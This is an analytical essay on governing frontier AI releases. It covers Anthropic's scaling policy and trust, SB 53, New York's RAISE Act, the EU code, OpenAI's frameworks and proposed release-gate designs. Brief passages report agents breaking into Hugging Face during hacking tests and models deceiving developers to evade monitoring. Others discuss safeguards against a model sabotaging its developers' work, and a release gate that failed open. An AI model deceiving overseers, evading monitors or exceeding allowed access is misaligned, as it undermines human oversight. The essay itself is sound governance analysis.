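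Version 3.0 kept capability thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses one. For each threshold, the policy now sets out what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated research, for instance, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

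Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic stopped alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The second is that nobody can yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need. Lists of controls had proved "overly rigid", so Anthropic now prefers to specify what a developer has to argue and to publish its own arguments in Risk Reports. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which are not firm commitments, and grades itself on them.

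Anthropic makes two conditional promises that limit its reasoning about competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong safety case. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. In that case, the main protection is that the board and the LTBT must approve an argument from marginal risk.

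Published judgement is also difficult to check when the evidence is secret. Zinner makes this criticism of the November announcement about automated research, because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not pass them on because Anthropic had redacted them. Anthropic said the material could help other developers to speed up, which may be true, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

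AI Lab Watch's complaint that the standard in OpenAI's framework is vague also applies to the "strong argument" in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic more or less concedes this, writing that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment and that third parties would ideally judge such arguments for all developers. Until they do, decisions depend less on rule checks and more on the judgement of two executives than they did under the old policy, so the people who can challenge those executives matter more.

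### What the trustees can do in law

The LTBT's legal power comes from a special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has no other vote on matters put to shareholders generally, and the share pays it nothing. Another special share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general vote, including in elections for the remaining directors.

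*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees opposed a release, they could replace directors, and the new directors could then instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That could take weeks, while a launch can happen in a day. Replacing directors is also a drastic response to a single disputed model, as OpenAI's directors discovered when they dismissed Altman. The power is more likely to work as a threat, because directors who know the trustees can remove them have a reason to listen.

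Even a majority on the board depends on the trustees filling their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the share offering. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of them was vacant. If its three directors had voted against a release and the other three for it, the chief executive would have had the casting vote.

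*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trust's share does not expire, but the founders lose theirs once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days.

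The critic Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also concludes, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Judging by these careers, the criticism about expertise is fair, although the trustees don't need to be engineers if they use their power to order an external review. It is harder to judge how easily others could overrule them, because the agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops described it.

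The trustees' powers over Risk Reports have a weaker basis than their power over directors. They exist only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the board can change after consulting the LTBT. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. So far the revisions have strengthened the trustees' position, since version 3.2 gave them the power to order reviews and approve reviewers. If the board removed those powers, the trustees could not veto the change, but they could replace the directors who voted for it.

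### Four decisions in 2026

Anthropic restrained itself several times in 2026 when its own policy didn't require it to:

| Decision | Who made or announced it | Did a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| April: Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, goes only to selected organizations | Anthropic. Under the policy, such decisions belong to the chief executive and the RSO | Apparently not, since hacking is not among the policy's thresholds |
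| Autumn: outside evaluators get lasting access inside the company | Amodei committed Anthropic to it | No. The policy provides for outsiders who review finished reports |
| 30 November: training of the next model starts at least six weeks late, in January | Amodei announced it | No |
| 30 November: no general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Amodei announced it | No |

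Anthropic held back Mythos shortly after version 3.1 of its policy took effect on 2 April. That version made explicit that the company could pause development or release in any circumstances it thought appropriate. The case is a good argument for allowing judgement as well as rules, because the thresholds listed in the policy gave no grounds for restricting the model.

The embedded evaluators may do more to inform release decisions than the reviewers of Risk Reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes them as having "employee-like access" and writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. They can ask about a worrying test result in the week it appears, without waiting for a finished report and perhaps before anyone has set a launch date. Their access does not by itself include a veto, and Anthropic can end it because the commitment is voluntary.

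In the same essay, Amodei called the November measures voluntary and unilateral and wrote that no incident had prompted them. The policy's conditional promises don't seem to have required them either, because Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close when OpenAI's latest model was about as capable as its own.

The pause in releases came at an awkward time for Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading on 19 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause 11 days later. In October, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) had advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Mowshowitz had interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down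 only if the whole industry did. The six-week training delay counts against that interpretation, although it was short and smaller-scale research continued.

The founders' 50.1 percent probably made the pause easier, because public shareholders who disliked it could not outvote them. But their majority also protects Amodei if he releases a model too early. On the day trading began, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* who would get to say no when safety and profit conflict. The chief executive said no in November, but the public record shows no case of the board or the trustees stopping a release he wanted, so their power to do so remains untested.

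Amodei hopes to formalize these steps over time. For now, the pause depends on his announcement, not the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so Anthropic could lift it without amending a rule or asking the trustees.

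## Laws that make release decisions answerable

Some safety promises now have legal force, unlike Anthropic's November pause on releases. They fall under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under all three, the company writes its own safety framework, and the authorities can act if the company doesn't follow it.

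| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company write down about who decides? | How it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding on a release, and its internal governance | Much the same | Who is responsible for risk at each level, and how the company reached the decision to go ahead |
| Can anyone forbid a release? | No | No | Signatories promise not to release a model with unacceptable risks, and the European Commission can have a model restricted or recalled |
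| What must it report, and to whom? | Incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 72 hours, to the state | Its framework, a report on each model, and incidents within 2 to 15 days, to the EU's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
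| Enforcement starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced by the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address. One is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally.

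A company could meet that requirement by writing that the chief executive reads the test report and decides. Unlike research ethics committees under the Common Rule, it doesn't have to record votes. Nor does it have to explain why an executive went against the reviewers' advice. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by launch, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

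The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share them with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. This partly fills a gap in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which doesn't guarantee that a complaint about the chief executive reaches the board.

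The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. A developer's loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception to get round its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack. The attorney general could reply that the tests were designed to measure hacking, not deception.

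The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

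California had gone through something similar. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the earlier bills, courts in both states could have ruled on whether a particular model was too dangerous to release, but under the enacted laws they can rule only on whether the company followed its own framework, published what it had to and told the truth.

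### The EU code

The EU code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show this some other way.

Before a release, signatories must decide whether the model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models) are acceptable, and they may go ahead only if they are. In a report to the AI Office, they must justify that conclusion, describe what could make it invalid and explain how they made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. This is the closest any of the three instruments comes to requiring a decision record, but the report doesn't have to include a vote count or the views of reviewers who disagreed.

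The AI Office normally receives the report when the model goes on the market, so it doesn't approve the launch. If the Office later finds a serious problem, the European Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the company for ignoring the request. These measures work for a model on the company's own servers but come too late once the weights have been published.

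*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies a weakness in the Act. The duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems (products built for some use), not for the models inside them. The code fills this gap with its own list of harms and deadlines, but a developer that hasn't signed it can dispute whether the duty applies.

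### Why a company might promise less

If a developer subject to SB 53 is late with a launch and skips outside tests, the penalty depends on the wording of its own framework. If the framework says that outside experts will test every model before release, the developer has broken it and could have to pay up to $1 million. If the framework says only that the developer will consult outside experts "where appropriate", the developer has probably broken nothing, although the public is exposed to the same risk.

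The law therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vague. The EU code weakens the incentive to be vague by setting its own minimum standards. For example, it requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

SB 53 also lets a company change its framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would allow a company to drop an inconvenient requirement, release the model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied at release, but the text doesn't settle which version applies.

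California's maximum fine is $1 million, only 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer that the main duties cover. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. An American company may worry more about the lawsuit than the fine, since a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and staff. However, only the attorney general can bring such a suit.

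After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is sensible for a client, but a company that follows it may well publish fewer commitments.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California and the EU code require. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 remains in force as company policy. The two differ in several ways:

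| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties if it thinks a release warrants this and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Models that only staff use | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets round oversight |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
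| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research | Hacking, several kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation and loss of control |

Not For Private Gain doubts OpenAI's commitment to the older framework and objects to the newer one's wording on outside testing and internal use. OpenAI said in May that the older framework "remains the foundation".

The critics are right about internal use. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model evades oversight. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions only that risk when defining which internal models it covers. Its opening section doesn't clearly cover other risks, such as a staff member using an unreleased model to help design a weapon.

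The gap on outside testing is smaller than the critics suggest, because the older promise already let OpenAI judge when outside tests were necessary. The softer wording also shouldn't reduce OpenAI's obligations in Europe, where the code requires it to use independent evaluators. The company's choice of "may" matters more in California, which has no such requirement.

The newer document is also broader in some respects, as it covers much smaller disasters and includes manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the *Preparedness Framework* a year earlier. These additions follow the wording of the laws, which suggests that legal requirements can widen a company's review as well as narrow its promises. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no danger levels for it, so a breach of this part of the newer document would be hard to prove.

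The *Frontier Governance Framework* has one firm rule on releases, which is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level without further safeguards that sufficiently reduce it. California could therefore fine OpenAI for a release even though SB 53 itself does not prohibit any, but it would have to show that the risk was unacceptable by a standard that OpenAI wrote and applies. The document does not identify who makes that decision. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the decision to the chief executive.

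The older framework may have some legal force in another way, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI kept telling the public that it followed the *Preparedness Framework* while its staff ignored it, the attorney general could sue over the statement. OpenAI would have a defence if it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

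Anthropic separated its legal document from its voluntary policy before OpenAI did. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a compliance framework and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. A company may reasonably want to experiment with rules that go beyond the law without risking a fine each time it revises them. As a result, at both companies, the document with the most detail about release decisions is the harder one for the state to enforce.

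### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI had already been accused of violating SB 53 before it published the new document. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having reached the High threshold for hacking. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke California law, Fortune reported. The group said the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards in such a case to protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The allegation relied on SB 53's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks.

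OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that its tests and the Safety Advisory Group's judgement indicated that this model could not. OpenAI also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no state action over the release appears to have become public since. This lack of public action is weak evidence that OpenAI was right, because investigations can take years and the attorney general may have had more urgent cases.

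If the case ever reached court, good faith might not be enough to protect OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses honest mistakes in statements but not failures to follow a framework. OpenAI would need to show that its interpretation was correct, or that the violation was too minor for more than a small fine. A critic could make this accusation only because the *Preparedness Framework* was specific enough to violate. A similar accusation would be harder to prove under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI warns that most of its levels for loss of control are exploratory and "may evolve substantially".

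### Federal review before release

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for approval before release. Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to give the government early access, and it concerns hacking. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. The detailed framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

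The government has other voluntary arrangements. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

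The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made the review look less voluntary. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic only ten days after the order. The administration approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 around 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the controls served as a threat to every other developer and contradicted the order's assurance that it created no licensing requirement. But the order states only that its own section on model releases authorizes no such requirement. The government used a different power against Anthropic, so it could block a model without violating the order's wording.

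The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law and then override state law. That would extend the same kind of rule to the whole country, but it could also prevent a state from restoring the ban on dangerous releases that New York dropped. California's experience would then matter well beyond the state, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that it already does. Amodei's outline for a federal law goes further than OpenAI's model of published frameworks by including evaluators embedded in each company and limits on the pace of AI development.

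### Whether the government should have a veto

A government veto would help with the problem Anthropic describes, that a developer who stops alone loses ground to less careful competitors. A regulator could apply the same standard to all the developers in its jurisdiction and would not lose revenue by refusing a release. The case for a veto is strongest for models whose weights the company plans to publish, because a fine after publication would come too late.

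In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* objected that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Secret criteria also invite favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who lets one political party use a powerful model before an election and keeps it from the other. The Center still thinks the executive may need the power to restrict models temporarily, provided that Congress requires public disclosure, lets courts review each decision and perhaps keeps the right to overturn it.

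These objections apply mainly to a secret veto. A regulator would be much harder to misuse if it had to publish its criteria and give written reasons, as a research ethics committee must when it rejects a study.

Opponents also worry about delay. Trump withdrew an earlier draft of the executive order in May because he feared it would hinder American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Supporters of regulating how people use AI, instead of the models themselves, argue that licensing would take away developers' freedom to experiment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes that argument but proposes a third approach, regulating large developers as companies.

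Waiting would still have a cost even if the criteria were published. Delaying a model only slightly better than those already on sale by a month could cost the developer a good deal and protect almost nobody. A veto limited to models that cross a published threshold would avoid most of that cost, but it would need a statute to be secure, and developers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech.

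### Harms the laws leave out

None of the three instruments requires a full ethics review. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, serious crimes by a model without human supervision, or loss of control. The imaginary recruitment model that marks down people with foreign names could reject a million applicants without posing a catastrophic risk under that definition. The RAISE Act also focuses on catastrophe.

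The EU code has a wider scope. Besides four named risks (weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation), signatories must consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. The harm must be large in scale and stem from the model's most advanced capabilities. Bias in the recruitment model might meet the first condition if the developer expected thousands of employers to use it. But marking down foreign names is not an advanced capability, so the developer could reasonably conclude that the code didn't require it to assess that bias before release.

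The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, with separate requirements for data quality, risk management and human oversight. Those duties fall mainly on the company that sells the hiring tool. The developer of the underlying model could release it without asking anyone whether it treats applicants fairly, and leave the tool's seller to check.

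## Published designs for release gates: a veto body, a score and an automated pipeline

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code leave developers to design most of their own release procedures. Three papers from 2026 propose designs. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* gives a committee a veto. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) turns the review into a score. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) automates the checks and adds human sign-off. Nobody appears to have tried any of the three on a real release.

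### A committee that can refuse

*Dial E* is mainly about university research that could end up in weapons or surveillance. Four events trigger its procedure:

| Trigger | What has to happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A grant from a defence agency, or for research with military as well as civilian uses | University staff write a memo on possible military uses, and the veto body decides | 10 days for the memo, 30 for the decision |
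| A licence for another organization to use the research | Staff write a similar memo, and the veto body approves the restrictions in the licence | 10 days for the memo |
| Deployment | The organizations involved describe the planned use, and the veto body approves it, requires changes or refuses | 30 days |
| Release in a public repository | The authors attach conditions that software can read, and the repository controls access | None |

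The last trigger comes closest to covering the publication of a model's weights, but its steps don't include a decision by the veto body. If the body misses its deadline on a grant, the university may accept the money, so a delay can have the same effect as approval. The paper doesn't specify what happens if the body misses a deadline on a deployment.

The body has eight to ten members. It reserves two or three seats for affected communities, such as people under heavy surveillance, and those communities choose their own representatives. The university pays these representatives and gives them access to independent lawyers. The other members are researchers, specialists in ethics or policy, a lawyer and sometimes outside experts.

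In the paper's sample charter, a veto needs five of eight votes. This rule is hard to reconcile with the paper's requirement that affected communities be able to block projects, because their two representatives would need the votes of three other members. A four–four split would also let a project go ahead, whereas the same split on an American research ethics committee stops a study.

University administrators can't override a veto, but a researcher can appeal to a separate board, which can reverse it for an error of fact or procedure. The committee also reviews every veto each year.

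The licence terms are meant to make the body's decisions enforceable outside the university. They might forbid mass surveillance of political opponents, require yearly reports and allow the university to inspect how the customer uses the technology. If the customer breaks the terms, the university can end the licence, claim compensation and ask a court to stop the use.

These terms make the conditions of an approval enforceable, but they don't stop a university from ignoring its own committee. To prevent that, the paper's design relies on university rules and on funders who cut off grants. An AI company could put similar restrictions in its customers' contracts, but it needs no licence to release its own model and doesn't depend on grants. According to the paper itself, a repository also can't stop people from copying a model and passing it on.

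The veto applies only to risks on a list fixed in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. This limit makes it harder for a hostile government or university to use the veto to suppress inconvenient research. It also means the imaginary recruitment model would probably never reach the committee.

The paper supports its case with a small mathematical model. In a chain of six decision-makers, only about 13 percent of responsibility is enforceable without a veto, compared with 100 percent with one. The 100 percent figure is an assumption, since the equations set it whenever a veto exists. The comparison with research ethics committees and export controls is better evidence that a veto can work, although both have legal backing.

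### A score that drops to zero

Amin and colleagues calculate a Moral Check Index (MCI) for each model. With shorter symbols than theirs, the formula is:

**MCI = G × (0.35F + 0.35J + 0.30M)**

- **F** (foresight) is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the team predicted possible failures and tested for them.
- **J** (justification) is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the team can trace each safeguard to a written human value and a named person.
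- **M** (monitoring) is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the company can detect problems after launch and return to an earlier version.
- **G** is 1 if the model passes every critical test and 0 if it fails any of them.

The numbers 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 are weights, which set how much each score counts. A model needs an MCI of at least 80. Two invented models show how the formula works:

| | Model A | Model B |
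|---|---|---|
| Foresight (F) | 96 | 95 |
| Justification (J) | 94 | 95 |
| Monitoring (M) | 95 | 45 |
| Weighted average | 95 | 80 |
| Critical tests | Fails one (G = 0) | Passes all (G = 1) |
| MCI | 0 | 80 |
| Result | Blocked | Passes |

The multiplier handles Model A well, because excellent paperwork shouldn't make up for a model that helps people make a biological weapon. But Model B passes even though its maker might not notice for weeks that criminals were misusing it. Elsewhere in the paper, Amin and colleagues set a separate minimum for each area, usually 75, which would stop Model B. They leave these minimums out of both the formula and their final condition for release, so whether Model B passes depends on which part of the paper an engineer implements.

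The multiplier also protects only against dangers on the list of critical tests. The paper's examples include biological hazards, cyberwarfare and mass manipulation, and one passage adds serious bias. The recruitment model could score zero if the company puts bias on its list, but otherwise it may lose a few points for justification and still pass.

The paper's standard for foresight is much weaker than it looks. It requires a Brier score of 0.25 or lower. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A team that answers "50 percent" to every question always scores exactly 0.25, so it can meet the standard without knowing anything about the model.

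A passing model then needs three digital signatures, from the lead AI safety engineer, the chief compliance officer and an oversight board that includes ethicists, lawyers and community advocates. A model with all three gets a digital token, and the company's servers run only models that have one. The board can block a model with a perfect score by withholding its signature, but it can't approve a model that has failed a critical test.

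Software gates can fail, although the paper calls its block impossible to bypass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that stopped enforcing its rule when a program it needed was missing. This single case doesn't show how common such failures are, but it supports the book-length guide's advice to cause them deliberately and check that the gate still enforces its rule.

Amin and colleagues base their design on a review of 130 studies of other systems, which can't show that their own design prevents harm. The review also gives two different figures for the number of records found in the database searches, 4,286 in the text and 589 in a table. Amin and colleagues leave it to future research to compare harm from systems with and without such gates.

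### Automated gates with human sign-off

Catapang places three gates at each of four stages: data collection, training, deployment and monitoring. A metric gate checks measurements such as fairness, a governance gate checks legal and procedural duties, and an "eco gate" checks carbon emissions and water use. Each decision passes, blocks or throttles (limits) the model, and comes with reasons and a signature.

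One of the paper's scenarios starts with a model that treats language groups differently. With invented figures, it could run like this:

1. Engineers finish a new version of a customer-service chatbot. It recommends a refund to 65 percent of English-speaking customers and 50 percent of Spanish-speaking ones.
2. The gap is 0.15, and the company's limit is 0.1. The gate blocks the version and opens a ticket with the affected group and some example cases.
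3. The engineers discover that most of the Spanish training examples were refusals. They add better examples and test again.
4. The gap falls to 0.04, so the gate passes the new version and records the measurement, the limit and the decision.
5. A reviewer, who could not approve the release before this fresh pass, examines the result and signs off. The company releases the chatbot.

The reviewer in the last step is still needed because the gate measures only the difference between the groups. If the engineers had closed the gap by making the chatbot refuse refunds to English-speaking customers who deserved them, the gate would have passed that version too.

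The exact wording of a rule also matters. In the paper's example, refund rates of 65 and 55 percent differ by exactly 0.10, and Catapang writes that a limit of "> 0.1" would flag this gap. Read literally, it wouldn't, because 0.10 is not more than 0.1. A person would probably understand what was meant, but a program would let the model through.

Human sign-off means different things in different scenarios. When a model exceeds its carbon budget, the gate limits or blocks it, and the platform owner records the trade-offs and signs the release record. Catapang doesn't require the model to pass the gate again in this case, so the signature could work as a waiver.

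Catapang says the design is untested and proposes a test. Two people would label each of 150 proposed changes and 40 incidents as safe or risky, without seeing the gates' decisions. Researchers would then count how often the gates blocked something safe or passed something risky. The company would have to set its limits beforehand, so nobody could adjust them to improve the results.

This is a good plan for testing the gates on clear cases. But if the reviewers still disagree too often after discussing their labels, the plan leaves the disputed items out of the main analysis and reports them separately, even though they may be the cases that most need an ethics review.

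### Trials of related designs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) applied a simpler gate to 38 test runs of an AI application. The gate rejected both runs with severe failures, whereas conventional software tests alone would have let all 38 through. In both, only 50 percent of the output had adequate supporting evidence, below the 80 percent the gate required. Two failures are a very small sample, and the gate tested the quality of answers, not whether releasing the application was ethical.

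Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried a broader review by people outside the development team. They applied it to a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method identifies problems particular to each system. However, they ran both pilots themselves, and the method ends in recommendations, so the study can't show what happens when reviewers refuse a release that managers want.

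### The judgement inside the rules

Rule checks already contain ethical judgements, because somebody has to choose what to measure, how much each result counts and where to set the limit. Model B passed with a score of 80. If F, J and M had equal weight, the same model would score 78.3 and the company would have to hold it back.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are value judgements and should vary between industries. They also write that "judgment cannot be reduced to a scalar loss function", meaning a single number for a computer to optimize. Their index still reduces much of the review to a single number, although it is not a loss function. They answer that the evidence behind the score remains open to audit. That helps only if auditors can also challenge how the score was calculated from the evidence, and the main text gives no formula for turning a team's documents into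 a score.

Even with perfect estimates of harm, someone would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from different kinds of release. For hacking, it found in June 2026 that the expected harm from public access to the most advanced models was above its acceptable range, and that only keeping them inside the company put the harm clearly below it. The paper describes its numbers as illustrative and calls for researchers to replace them with estimates based on past attacks.

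Companies make a similar choice when they set capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that these thresholds use a model's abilities as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. Two models with the same hacking score can pose very different risks if one company checks its customers and the other publishes the weights.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) accepts that a limit is a value judgement and proposes making that judgement openly, before anyone certifies the system. If a medical chatbot gives a million answers a month, a permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 bad answers a month, and 1 in 10,000 allows 100. Patients and doctors can debate those numbers before the launch. This is a sensible way to set a limit, but it covers only failures that someone has thought to count.

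### How rules protect reviewers

A reviewer who finds a serious problem the evening before a launch may get a call from the chief executive when advertising has already started and a competitor is releasing a similar model the next week. If the reviewer has only personal judgement to rely on, the executive needs to persuade just one tired person. But if the model exceeds a limit the company set in advance, the executive has to change a written rule, which leaves evidence.

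Amin and colleagues argue that automatic blocks protect compliance staff from coercion. Their design also keeps a model off the servers by default until somebody proves that it may be released, so safety staff don't have to use up their influence delaying each launch.

Human oversight often fails when a procedure gives people an unrealistic task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required. A part-time ethics board that has to review a long test report might have the same problem.

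Fixed rules still move some of the pressure to the people who set the limits, and Catapang admits that a company could choose lenient ones to avoid blocking its products. But it is harder to design a lenient rule for a model that nobody has tested than to excuse a known failure. This advantage is lost if the company can change the limit after seeing the result.

Rules can also weaken the review they were meant to support. If software handles all the routine cases, as Meta intends, managers may decide that they need fewer reviewers, and those who remain may assume that a passing score is enough. As a precaution, reviewers could write down their concerns before they see the score. Catapang's plan hides the gates' decisions from reviewers during the evaluation, and a company could do the same in real reviews.

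### Two stops that cannot cancel each other

Rule checks and ethics review both involve values, so their subject matter can't be fully separate, but a company can still separate their powers. It can require a model to pass both, so that reviewers can't override a failed test and a good score can't override the reviewers' refusal. Paragraph 11 of OpenAI's agreement with California provides only the second of these protections, by letting a committee stop a model that has passed the tests.

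This arrangement has the main benefit of each method. The rules still apply when reviewers are under pressure, and reviewers can respond to harms the rules don't cover. However, it also holds back more models that should be released.

The easiest objection to answer is that a test is faulty. If the hacking test contains a mistake, the company should correct it for every model, record who approved the correction and run the test again. People outside the launch team should approve the change, because otherwise the team could pass off a waiver as a correction.

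An urgent repair is harder to handle. Suppose a model already on sale has a flaw that lets criminals take over users' computers. Engineers fix it, but the new version narrowly fails a fairness test. Two absolute stops would block the new version and leave the more dangerous one in use. The company could withdraw the old version, but hospitals or emergency services might depend on it.

For such cases, a company probably needs a narrow exception that expires after a few days and requires approval from both the reviewers and the directors. It should record any use of the exception as an override and give its reasons, as a department head normally must when waiving the Common Rule.

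A release gate also needs a rule for missing test results. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for applications that answer questions from documents, never counts a missing result as a pass and instead sends the case to a person. It also lets a company decide in advance which failures block a release and which only call for human review. This division is practical, but choosing which failures go in each group is another value judgement.

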